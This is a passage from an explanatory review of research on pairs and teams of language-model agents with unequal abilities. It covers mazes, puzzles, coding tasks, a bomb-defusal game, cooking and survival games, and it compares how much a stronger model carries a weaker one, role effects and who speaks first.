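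The researchers paired three strong models with the same weak one, GPT-4.1 nano, in both speaking orders. They ran every puzzle 50 times for each arrangement. Two copies of nano scored 0.352.

| Stronger partner | Its self-play score | With nano, stronger model first | With nano, nano first | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.73–0.74 |
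| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.61–0.70 |

Every pair closed more than half of the gap, and none closed all of it. Sun and colleagues describe the pairs as "pulled toward the stronger member", meaning that each pair lost less from collaboration than the average of what its two models lose in self-play.

A strong partner also seems to help less on puzzles where collaboration is hard. Sun and colleagues plotted each pair's loss on each puzzle, as a share of the solo score, against the average loss of its two members in self-play. The best-fit line is *y* = 1.57*x* − 0.35. If the members lose 30% on average, the line predicts that the mixed pair will lose only 12%. If they lose 50%, it predicts about 44%, and at around 61% the mixed pair does no better than its members' average. The points are scattered, so the line is only a rough guide.

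Averaged over the two orders, all three pairs in the table scored between 0.72 and 0.73, although the stronger partners' self-play scores range from 0.80 to 0.93. The researchers don't discuss this pattern. GPT-5 scored clearly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro when each was paired with a copy of itself, but no higher when each was paired with nano. DeepSeek closed the largest share of the gap mainly because its self-play score is the lowest of the three, which left it the smallest gap to close. Nano seems to limit the pair to about 0.73, whichever model it is paired with. This would make sense if the strong models can solve the puzzles once they have the facts, but have trouble getting nano's half of the facts correctly.

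Three pairs are too few to establish this, and the maze results fit it only loosely. Three models that scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in self-play scored between 0.58 and 0.70 with GPT-4.1 mini. The choice of strong partner therefore mattered in the mazes, but self-play scores did not predict which partner would be best. Partners can also differ in how well they draw out information. Sun and colleagues found that on spatial and relational puzzles, mixed pairs asked each other specific questions more often than same-model pairs did, perhaps because the differences between the models made such questions necessary.

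Sun and colleagues say their mixed-pair results show that a pattern exists, not how large it is. They tested only one weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, so we can't tell which results are peculiar to it. GPT-5 is the only other model from the same company, so the experiment also can't detect an effect of model family. The puzzles are artificial too. Each has a definite answer and facts divided cleanly between the partners, whereas people working together on a document or a program often don't know which facts their partner lacks.

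### Why the two studies sound different

Davidson and colleagues emphasise how far pairs fall short of the stronger model's level, while Sun and colleagues emphasise how far they exceed the midpoint between the two models. Both descriptions fit a pair that closes 65% of the gap, which is roughly what GPT-5 achieved with GPT-5 nano in the mazes and with GPT-4.1 nano in the puzzles. In both studies, the stronger model in a clearly unequal pair usually carried the weaker one partway, and very rarely all the way.

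The maze pairs did somewhat worse, with a median share of 0.57 compared with 0.65 to 0.82 in the puzzles. One likely reason is that the mazes involve more varied pairs, including some in which the stronger model wasn't very good either. Another is that mazes are spatial, and Sun and colleagues found that splitting a puzzle between two agents lowers scores most when the puzzle is spatial. Two copies of a model lost 44% of the solo score on spatial puzzles, compared with 24% on relational puzzles and 15% on constraint puzzles.

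The rules may matter too. In the maze, both partners must approve every step. In the puzzles, either agent could end the conversation by submitting an answer, and in at least one conversation an agent did so before its partner could check the proposed route. This can lead to mistakes, but it also lets a strong model collect its partner's facts and solve the puzzle alone. The weaker model then only has to report its facts accurately, without following the whole solution.

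### Pairs of coding agents

Programming tasks can help show whether the same holds for real work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 such tasks, built from twelve open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible but usually touch the same code, so agents who don't coordinate are likely to break each other's work.

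The task is close to conjunctive, because the pair fails if either feature fails. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on about 25% of the tasks when paired with a copy of themselves, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between the agents' changes but did not significantly raise the success rate.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as though that work would not exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and its partner usually couldn't check because it couldn't see the other copy of the code. The strong maze partner similarly can't check what it is told about a square it can't see.

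Splitting the work need not reduce success this much. In the version for the October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same conditions, compared with three in ten for agents. Newer models and better arrangements have also improved agents' results. *Relic* (2026), published in September, reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent solved 26. Two agents working as equals solved 13 in the benchmark's standard arrangement and 28 in the new system. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to be meaningful on so few tasks, but the increase from 13 to 28 came without a change of model.

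All of these results come from pairs of identical models. CooperBench can also pair different models, and unequal pairs would be interesting there because the rules let the agents redistribute the work. A weak agent could pass on the description of its feature and leave the programming to its partner. In the maze, a weak agent can't hand over its job as easily because it has to approve every move.

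The little direct evidence on mixed coding pairs is hard to interpret. *AgentRoom* (2026), an August study of agents that edit a shared workspace at the same time, compares pairs on one task. A language model judged the results, giving an average score of 0.669 to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.721 to Sonnet with OpenAI's Codex, and 0.542 to Sonnet with Gemini. The number of passing tests ranks the pairs differently: 32.8 for the two Sonnets, 16 for Sonnet with Codex, and 22 for Sonnet with Gemini. Each mixed pair has only three judged runs, and the paper describes the comparison as exploratory. It also doesn't pair Codex or Gemini with a copy of itself, so the share of the gap closed can't be calculated.

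The most recent models have at least worked together in games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) had coding agents write programs to play two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, then paired programs written by different models. The programs were generally compatible, although the models had never coordinated. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two most capable models in the test, produced the best mixed pair, while some other pairs scored lower than their members did in self-play. The models had finished their work before the game began, so the partners could not question or correct each other in conversation.

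## Tasks that give the partners different jobs

In the mazes and puzzles, each partner described half of the facts and helped find a solution. Many teams instead give the partners different jobs. For example, one agent operates a program while another looks up the instructions. The same two models can then get quite different results depending on which one does which job.

### A bomb and its manual

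The clearest evidence comes from *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play both roles in *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a 2015 video game for two players. The Defuser can see and handle a bomb but has no instructions, while the Expert has the manual but can't see the bomb.

Each bomb carries one or more puzzles. For example, the Defuser describes a row of coloured wires, and the Expert finds the page on wires and works out which one to cut. The right move often depends on details elsewhere on the bomb, such as the number of batteries or whether the serial number ends in an odd digit. The Expert has to realise that these details matter and ask for them, and the Defuser has to turn the bomb around to look. The players lose if they make three mistakes or run out of time.

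The two agents have separate contexts and can only exchange text. The Defuser sees screenshots in which letters mark everything it can click, so it chooses a letter instead of aiming a click. Both agents can reason briefly before they act, but the researchers switched off the long hidden reasoning that some of the models normally use.

Parekh and colleagues paired five models in every combination and in both jobs, using bombs with a single puzzle. They stopped the clock while the models were writing and advanced the game by three seconds each time the Defuser took a turn, so a slow or wordy model lost nothing. (In the game's normal mode the clock keeps running.) There were eleven types of puzzle and ten bombs of each type, and each pairing tried all 110 bombs once. These are the percentages they defused:

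| Defuser | Expert: Sonnet 4.6 | Expert: Gemini 3 Flash | Expert: GPT-5.2 | Expert: InternVL 3.5 | Expert: Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the self-play scores. InternVL 3.5 and Qwen3.5 are much smaller than the other three models, with 38 and 27 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. With 110 attempts, a success rate *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 110), which is nearly 5 points for the highest scores and about 2 for the lowest, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

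Sonnet and Qwen scored 39.1% and 10.9% in self-play. Together they defused 23.6% of the bombs when Sonnet was the Defuser and 16.4% when Qwen was. Sonnet closed 45% of the gap in the first arrangement and 20% in the second. The difference of 7 points could be luck, but the other clearly unequal pairs show the same pattern. Here the share of the gap closed is in brackets:

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger model defuses | Weaker model defuses |
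|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 | 23.6% (0.45) | 16.4% (0.20) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and InternVL 3.5 | 20.9% (0.31) | 10.9% (−0.07) |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 22.7% (0.43) | 12.7% (0.07) |
| GPT-5.2 and InternVL 3.5 | 22.7% (0.39) | 6.4% (−0.25) |

These four pairs average 22.5% when the stronger model defuses and 11.6% when the weaker one does. Over 440 attempts, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The two weaker models average 11.8% in self-play. On average, then, a weak Defuser did no better with a strong Expert, while a strong Defuser made up for roughly 40% of the gap left by a weak Expert.

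Parekh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the whole set of pairings. The best and worst Defusers are 22.6 points apart when averaged over all partners, and the best and worst Experts are 12.5 points apart. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 13.5, but its own table gives 12.5.)

### Why a weak Defuser does more damage

InternVL scored highest as a Defuser, 12.7%, with a copy of itself as the Expert, and slightly lower with every other Expert. The main cause seems to be that InternVL often can't carry out an instruction. In 28.4% of its attempts to click on something in a puzzle, it gave a letter that wasn't on the screen, compared with 0.4% or less for the three large models. Better advice from an Expert can't fix such an error. Even when the researchers removed the partner and let InternVL read the manual itself, it scored only 13.6%.

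Qwen, by contrast, defused 24.5% of the bombs when it had the manual and no partner, but no more than 16.4% with any of the five Experts. It could evidently see and click well enough to do better than it did in a pair, so some of its failures in pairs must come from the conversation, where the Expert's only information about the bomb is what Qwen describes.

Two smaller tests suggest how such descriptions go wrong. When the researchers showed the models a picture of a puzzle and asked a question that fitted several parts of it, the models recognised the ambiguity only 7.3% of the time on average. A Defuser with this weakness will often answer a vague question about "the wire" without asking which wire the Expert means. The models also used different names for the odd symbols in one type of puzzle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 described one symbol as a smiley face, and Qwen as a magnet. An Expert searching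 the manual for a magnet could easily pick the wrong symbol, however well it reasons.

Strong Defusers may also have succeeded with weak Experts because they had learned the game from their training data. Its manual has been online for years. With neither a manual nor a partner, Sonnet defused 26.4% of the bombs and GPT-5.2 defused 23.6%, compared with 2.7% for a program that chose plausible actions at random. With Qwen or InternVL as the Expert, the same two models defused between 20.9% and 23.6%, so the weak Experts may have contributed nothing.

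Remembering the manual affects the comparison between the jobs, because a Defuser that remembers it can partly do without its Expert. An Expert gains little from memory, since it already has a copy of the manual and can't remember a bomb that the software has just generated. Parekh and colleagues instructed the models to use only the information in front of them, but found that they drew on their memory anyway. The Defuser might matter less in a version of the game with new rules, which the researchers propose as future work.

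The paper also concludes that communication is itself a source of error, because four of the five models did better alone with the manual than in pairs. But the figure for pairs is an average over all five Experts, so it includes the effect of weak partners. Self-play is a fairer comparison:

| Model | Alone with the manual | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 38.2% |
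| Qwen3.5 | 24.5% | 10.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.7% | 20.9% |

Only Qwen did clearly worse with a copy of itself than alone. The collaboration tax was close to zero for Sonnet and InternVL, and negative for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, though the figure for GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. Splitting the task hurt performance much less here than in the mazes, perhaps because each player holds a coherent set of information and has a clear idea of what the other needs.

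Having to talk may even help in some puzzles. In Memory, the right button depends on what the player pressed in earlier stages. Two copies of Sonnet solved it in eight of ten attempts, but a single Sonnet with the manual solved it twice. Parekh and colleagues point out that the Defuser has to report every stage to the Expert in writing, so the Expert can look up earlier stages in the conversation. A single agent has no such reason to write them down.

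### Gemini with two strong partners

The score depends on which models are paired as well as which job each one holds. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash defused 20.9% of the bombs. With Gemini as Sonnet's Expert, the pair defused 40.9%, slightly above Sonnet's self-play score, so Sonnet fully carried Gemini. When they swapped jobs, Sonnet almost fully carried Gemini, with a score of 37.3% and a share of 0.90.

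GPT-5.2 and Sonnet perform about equally well in self-play, but GPT-5.2 was a much less useful Expert for Gemini. With Gemini as the Defuser and GPT-5.2 as the Expert, the pair scored 13.6%, which is below Gemini's self-play score and nearly 24 points below the score with Sonnet in place of GPT-5.2. That difference is about four times its standard error. With the roles reversed, Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored 33.6%.

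Parekh and colleagues suggest that the companies' training methods give models different styles of communication, some of which fit together better than others. They also noticed that Sonnet was more willing to hold back an instruction and ask a question when a description looked unreliable. That would help any Defuser that misreads the bomb. However, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Sonnet in a separate test of whether an Expert recognises incomplete or false descriptions. It apparently has the ability and may just use it less during the game, though nobody has tested this directly.

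Gemini also did best of the five models in the separate tests of reading the manual and seeing the bomb, but it was mediocre with most partners. A user choosing a model for one of these jobs would learn more from testing the actual pair than from testing the model by itself, including in self-play.

### Asking for help and giving it

In the cooking game *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two agents share a kitchen but can reach different equipment. For example, one has the chopping board and the blender, and the other has the pot and the oven. They pass food across a counter. Only one agent has the recipe, and it has to recognise what it can't do itself and ask its partner to do it. The 30 recipes range from a baked sweet potato to patties made from three ingredients. A pair fails if it takes more than one and a half times the shortest possible time.

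The researchers scored requests and responses separately, counting each as correct if it would move the recipe forward. Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at asking. Responses also tended to be right when the requests were right, so the agent that had to start the cooperation usually held the pair back. On the hardest recipes, two copies of GPT-4o succeeded 4% of the time and two copies of DeepSeek-R1 30%, whereas pairs of people almost always succeeded.

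If this is also true of unequal pairs, the weaker model should help and leave the recipe to its partner. The experiment can't confirm this, because every pair was two copies of the same model, and most of the models date from 2024. A follow-up, *Beyond Task Success* (2026), used the same kitchen to pair models from three families in different roles, and it reports "strong role-pairing effects". It also found that pairs that finished the recipe often wasted actions or left requests unanswered, so a pair can succeed at the task and still work together poorly.

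The harness, the software around the models, also affects the results in this kitchen. Meireles, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, warn that it can change scores on such tests significantly. A model that seems bad at asking for help might do better with different prompts.

### Three jobs in a survival world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a game for teams of three agents, so a single strong model has two partners to carry. The agents explore a world with nine levels, where they gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and avoid starving. At every step, each agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses one action. It can also send its teammates a message and keep private notes.

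The warrior makes swords and arrows and does twice the normal damage in close combat. The forager collects water and food, and the miner makes pickaxes and torches. An agent can attempt another role's special tasks, but on the Hard setting it succeeds only 10% of the time.

The game gives agents base reward for ordinary achievements, such as collecting iron or defeating a zombie, and coordination reward for achievements that involve teamwork. Two or three agents may have to strike the same block at the same step, or one may have to start a job and another finish it a few steps later. In some joint tasks, an agent can also act alone for a smaller reward. Each achievement counts once per game, however many agents unlock it, and the researchers express each kind of reward as a percentage of the maximum.

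Six of the 13 models they tested also played in mixed teams. Playing in teams of three copies on Hard, they scored:

| Model | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3% | 3.2% |

All these scores are low. Three of the researchers played one game on Hard and reached 24.4% and 18.9% after only 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

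GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base reward of all the models, ahead of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. But it earned less than half as much coordination reward as Gemma, and the confidence intervals for the two don't overlap. Averaged over the three difficulty settings, teams of GPT-5.4 traded materials more than any other team, 49 times per game compared with 29 for Gemini. However, they revived fallen teammates about half as often as Gemini's teams did, and they rarely managed the tasks that required several agents to act together.

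### What happened when the teams were mixed

Tessera and colleagues compared each mixed team with the average of its three members' self-play scores. The paper reports the differences from this average, which are enough to work out what each team scored:

| Warrior, forager, miner | Base: members' average | Base: mixed team | Coordination: members' average | Coordination: mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
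| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 11.0 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen3.6 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 9.0 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 8.6 |

Coordination reward fell below the average in all six teams, by 3.3 points overall. Base reward rose in five of them, with a mean gain of 1.1 points across all six. The team of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 31B earned nearly as much base reward as three copies of Gemini, but well under half as much coordination reward.

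The last two rows show the same three models in different jobs. The team scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner. Gemma 31B is the weakest of the three in self-play, where three copies of it score 8.8. Replacing two of those copies with Gemini and Gemma 26B, which both do better in self-play, did not improve the team in either arrangement, and apparently made it much worse in the first.

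Gemini may have been more useful as the miner because the whole team needs pickaxes to get stone, iron and diamonds, and its teammates can rarely make their own on the Hard setting. But the researchers changed all three jobs at once, so the improvement could equally have come from giving the Gemma models jobs that suited them better.

These figures are also quite uncertain. Each team played ten games, except the all-Gemma team, which played twenty. Gemini's self-play score of 17.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 13.5 to 21.5, and it is part of the average for four of the six teams. If the three copies of Gemini were lucky, all four of those teams look worse than they are. That could explain part of the fall in coordination, but probably not all of it, since coordination also fell in the two teams without Gemini. Tessera and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence.

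### Why the two rewards moved apart

The researchers suggest that agents running on different models may struggle to align their messages, plans and actions. The private notes give this some support. Across the three difficulty settings, 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma 31B's. Three copies of Gemini might all reach a block on time because each had planned to, whereas a lone Gemini would have to wait for teammates that think only about their next move.

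But some of the result may come from how the two rewards combine the agents' work, rather than from a clash between models. Base reward is mostly disjunctive, since one agent is usually enough to earn a base achievement, though it may need a tool that another agent made. Coordination reward is mostly conjunctive, since several agents have to do their part.

Suppose one model always succeeds at iron tasks and always fails at zombie tasks, while another does the reverse. A team of copies of either model succeeds at half of the tasks. A mixed team succeeds at all of them if one capable agent is enough, and at none if every agent has to do its part. Mixing models can therefore change a team's score without any agent becoming better or worse at teamwork.

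The same holds in general for agents that work independently. Let three models do their part of a task with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If all three agents must succeed, then:

mixed team's success rate = *abc*

average of the three same-model teams = (*a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³) ÷ 3

The average is never smaller than *abc*, because the arithmetic mean of three non-negative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. If one success is enough, the same inequality applies to the probabilities of failure, so the mixed team fails no more often than the same-model teams do on average. A mixed team that gets no help from its strongest member should therefore score at or below the average on conjunctive tasks and at or above it on disjunctive ones. The ALEM results differ from the average in these directions.

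On a conjunctive task, a mixed team without such help can therefore score at most the cube root of the product of its members' self-play scores. For Gemini with the two larger Gemma models, this limit is about 11.3, and the team scored 5.0 and 8.6. The other four teams were also below their limits. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that every coordination task needs all three agents and that a model is equally good at every job. Still, a team that clearly exceeded its limit, as o3 and GPT-4.1 mini did in the mazes, would be good evidence that the strong model had helped the others, and none of the ALEM teams did so.

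The tasks may explain the difference. A maze pair has time to sort out a misunderstanding before it moves. In ALEM the world changes at every step, and three agents may have to stand around the same block, face it and act at the same moment. Even when all the teammates were copies of the same model, Gemini earned only 18% of the available reward for the strictest of these tasks, and no other model earned more than 9%. A strong model can propose the target and the timing, but the attempt still fails if one teammate arrives a step late.

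## Who speaks first, and handing over to the weaker model

Partners with identical jobs still differ in one way, because one of them has to write the first message. In the maze experiment, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Nothing else about the set-up changed. Davidson and colleagues saw the same tendency in most of their mixed pairs, though its size varied a lot:

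| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger model opens | Weaker model opens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
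| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Of the 16 pairs whose self-play scores differ by at least 0.3, 13 did better when the stronger model opened. The average difference across the 16 was 0.09. Individual scores have margins of error between 0.03 and 0.11, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

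A pair's score depends on more than the opener's strength. GPT-4.1 mini took part in seven mixed pairs, and all seven scored lower when it opened. Grok 3, one of its partners, does about equally well in self-play (0.41 against 0.39). That pair scored 0.42 and reached the goal in 26% of runs when Grok 3 opened, but scored 0.16 and never reached the goal when GPT-4.1 mini opened. GPT-4.1 mini seems to be an unusually bad opener. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a strong model, may have the same problem, since it tends to send short messages. It did slightly better with both of its partners when they opened, but these differences are within the margin of error.

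### Two opening messages

Davidson and colleagues print examples of how o3 and GPT-4.1 mini begin. In one, o3 states that the rows and columns run from 0 to 5, explains the symbols, and copies out its half of the map row by row. It gives the start as (0,0) and the goal as (5,5). It then proposes moving down to (1,0) and asks whether that square is open on its partner's map and what else the partner can see nearby and along the likely route.

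GPT-4.1 mini's opening defines the symbols on its map but doesn't propose a coordinate system or clearly give the pair's starting position, so the partner has to guess or ask.

The reply to o3's message shows what a good opening can do. GPT-4.1 mini answered in o3's coordinates and went through the squares that o3 had asked about. Among them was a wall at (2,0), directly below the square o3 wanted to enter and invisible on o3's own map. A weak model that often keeps its map to itself had revealed a useful private fact in its first reply, because its partner had asked for it in a form that was easy to answer. (It then agreed to the move down anyway, so the better format did not bring better judgement with it.)

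The stronger model can also imitate the weaker one. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 copied part of its format. It still suggested a coordinate system but no longer tried to establish the whole map, and discussed only the nearby squares and the next move. Many of the smaller models play this way. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 often didn't share their maps at all and asked about squares as they came to them. They also tended to give moves as directions, such as "down", which makes it harder to keep track of the current position.

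Playing one move at a time is risky because an open square can lead to a dead end. Conversations averaged 0.75 when the agents planned more than three moves ahead and 0.47 when they did not. Stronger models plan ahead more often, so the whole difference can't be attributed to planning.

The researchers gave each conversation a grounding score. Each agent could earn one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map, and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the outset, or one if it did so gradually. Dividing the total by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. Across 53 pairings, the correlation between this score and the weighted outcome was 0.69.

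Planning ahead had no measurable benefit in conversations with a grounding score of 0, after adjustment for model strength, model family and other factors. At a score of 1, it was associated with a gain of about 0.24. This is to be expected, since an agent that plans a whole route without its partner's half of the map is guessing. However, the analysis is observational, and language models did the labelling. The evidence for imitation itself is weaker, consisting of a few printed conversations and a finding that agents on average adjusted the length of their messages towards their partner's.

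### Letting the strong model start and the weak one finish

If the opening matters so much, paying for a strong model at the start may be enough. Davidson and colleagues call this relay inference. A company that can't stop the other side from using a weak model could use a strong one for its own first message and then switch to a cheap one.

The experiment used o3 as the strong model and either GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak one:

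1. o3 and the weak model start a conversation, with o3 writing first.
2. The researchers keep the first *K* turns, where *K* is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and discard the rest.
3. A second copy of the weak model takes o3's place. It has o3's half of the map and the *K* turns in its context.
4. The two copies of the weak model finish the maze.

A second version tests whether o3 can rescue a weak pair. Two copies of the weak model write the first *K* turns, and then o3 replaces one of the copies. The researchers ran each pairing at least 100 times for each value of *K*.

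When *K* is 2, o3 writes only the first message and is not involved after the reply. That message still greatly improved the results for both weak models, and the paper describes the relay as closing "much of the gap". For comparison, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini score 0.39 without help, while o3 and GPT-4.1 mini score 0.77 when o3 opens and stays to the end. Flash-Lite benefited although it was not an especially bad opener in its other pairs, so a good first message apparently helps even when it doesn't replace a terrible one.

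Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation worked less well. o3 had trouble recovering once the weak models had exchanged four messages, and the more they exchanged, the harder it became. Most maze conversations last 20 to 40 messages, so o3 still writes many more messages when it joins after the fourth turn than when it only opens. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a strong model can be cheaper and more effective as an opener than as a backup expert.

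In its first message, o3 can't solve the maze and leave the weak models to follow the route, because it has only half of the map at that point. It can suggest a direction, but it doesn't know where the walls are on its partner's half. This rules out o3 handing over a complete route only for *K* = 2. By its second message o3 has read a reply, and it could give a complete route if the partner described its map fully. The *K* = 2 runs are therefore the clearest evidence that the opening itself matters.

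Even then, o3 may contribute more than a good format. Its message can include a careful copy of its half of the map, whereas weak models often fail to share their half and sometimes misread it. Some of the gain could come from this copy rather than from the coordinate system or the questions. Having o3 send only the coordinate system and the questions would help separate these effects.

The rescue result also has two possible causes. The weak models may have established a bad way of talking, which o3 then copies. Or they may already have walked into a wall, which ends the game. A pair can make several moves by the eighth turn, so o3 probably joined some games when it could no longer win them.

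### Handovers between coding agents

A study of programming can partly separate bad text from bad work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) had one model start fixing a software bug and another take over partway. The setup is a single agent whose model changes, not a conversation between partners. The study paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub.

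The handover happened at one of seven points, the latest being the median number of steps that the starting model needed for tasks of that difficulty. The new model always received the edited files. In one version it also received the full history, meaning everything the previous model had written and every tool result. In another it received no history.

The table gives the share of the gap closed, calculated from the pass rates of the two models working alone:

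| Handover | Models | With full history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker starts, stronger finishes | Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker starts, stronger finishes | GPT-5.6 | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger starts, weaker finishes | Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger starts, weaker finishes | GPT-5.6 | 79% | 53% |

Deleting the weaker model's history helped the stronger one, even though the edited files stayed the same. So the text itself must have hurt the stronger model's performance, perhaps by leading it down the wrong path. Deleting the stronger model's history hurt the weaker one, which evidently used it as guidance. Both results fit the maze experiment, where o3's opening helped weak models and their conversation hampered o3.

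With the full history, starting with the stronger model was clearly better only for the GPT-5.6 pair. For the Claude pair, the two orders solved nearly equal shares of the tasks. Runs that began with Haiku and ended with Opus cost $1.61 on average, while Opus alone cost $0.72. Discarding Haiku's work at the handover point and letting Opus start again cost $0.90, including the discarded work, and solved 79.2% of the tasks, compared with 69.2% when Opus continued from Haiku's attempt.

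Something similar might help when o3 takes over late in the maze. As long as the pair hadn't hit a wall, o3 could ignore the earlier messages and ask its partner to restart the map exchange. The maze experiment didn't test this, and o3 didn't do it reliably on its own.

How well a handover works also depends on the particular models. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the earlier part of a conversation with a user and another continue it. On a test of following instructions, switching models for a single turn changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with keeping the same model. Some models did worse after almost any other model's text, while others did better. A relay that works with o3 and GPT-4.1 mini might therefore fail with a different pair.

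*Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) proposes a more flexible relay, which starts with the model most confident about the problem rather than always the strongest overall. When that model's confidence drops, the system compares all the models' confidence scores again and the highest-scoring model continues. The scores need calibration first, because some models report high confidence more readily than others. The paper finds that models have complementary strengths at different stages of reasoning, in which case a fixed rule of strong first, weak second would waste some of those strengths.

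### When the opener hardly matters

The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues is the closest available check on the order effect, and its results don't confirm the effect. GPT-4.1 nano's scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely depended on which model spoke first. Its score with GPT-5 was higher when nano spoke first (0.756) than when GPT-5 did (0.706).

Sun and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages, but each covers about 1,600 runs (32 puzzles, 50 times each). A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.73 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.73 × 0.27), about 0.44. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is then at most 0.016. GPT-5's difference of 0.05 is three times as large, so it is probably not just variation between runs, although a different set of puzzles might give a different result.

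The mix of puzzles may explain part of the disagreement with the maze study, since only 11 of the 32 are spatial. In a maze, the partners have to invent a way to refer to squares, and they often adopt the one in the first message. A family tree or a meeting schedule comes with names that both partners already share, so a vague first message does less harm. If speaking order mattered as much on the spatial puzzles as it did on average in the mazes (0.09) and not at all on the others, the overall difference would be about 0.03.

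The rules for ending the game may also matter, and could favour the opposite order. Either agent can submit the final answer to a puzzle. If the opener shares its half of the facts, the second speaker is the first to hold both halves and can answer straight away.

When nano opens, GPT-5 can be the first to attempt an answer, and it solves almost every puzzle once it has all the facts. When GPT-5 opens, nano can attempt an answer first. This would explain why GPT-5 scores better as the second speaker, but not why Sonnet and DeepSeek did about equally well in both positions.

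Nano might also write better first messages than GPT-4.1 mini, or its partners might be better at asking for what it leaves out. Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are newer than o3, and a model that asks for missing facts is hurt less by a poor first message. Running the same pairs on both sets of tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Order in debates

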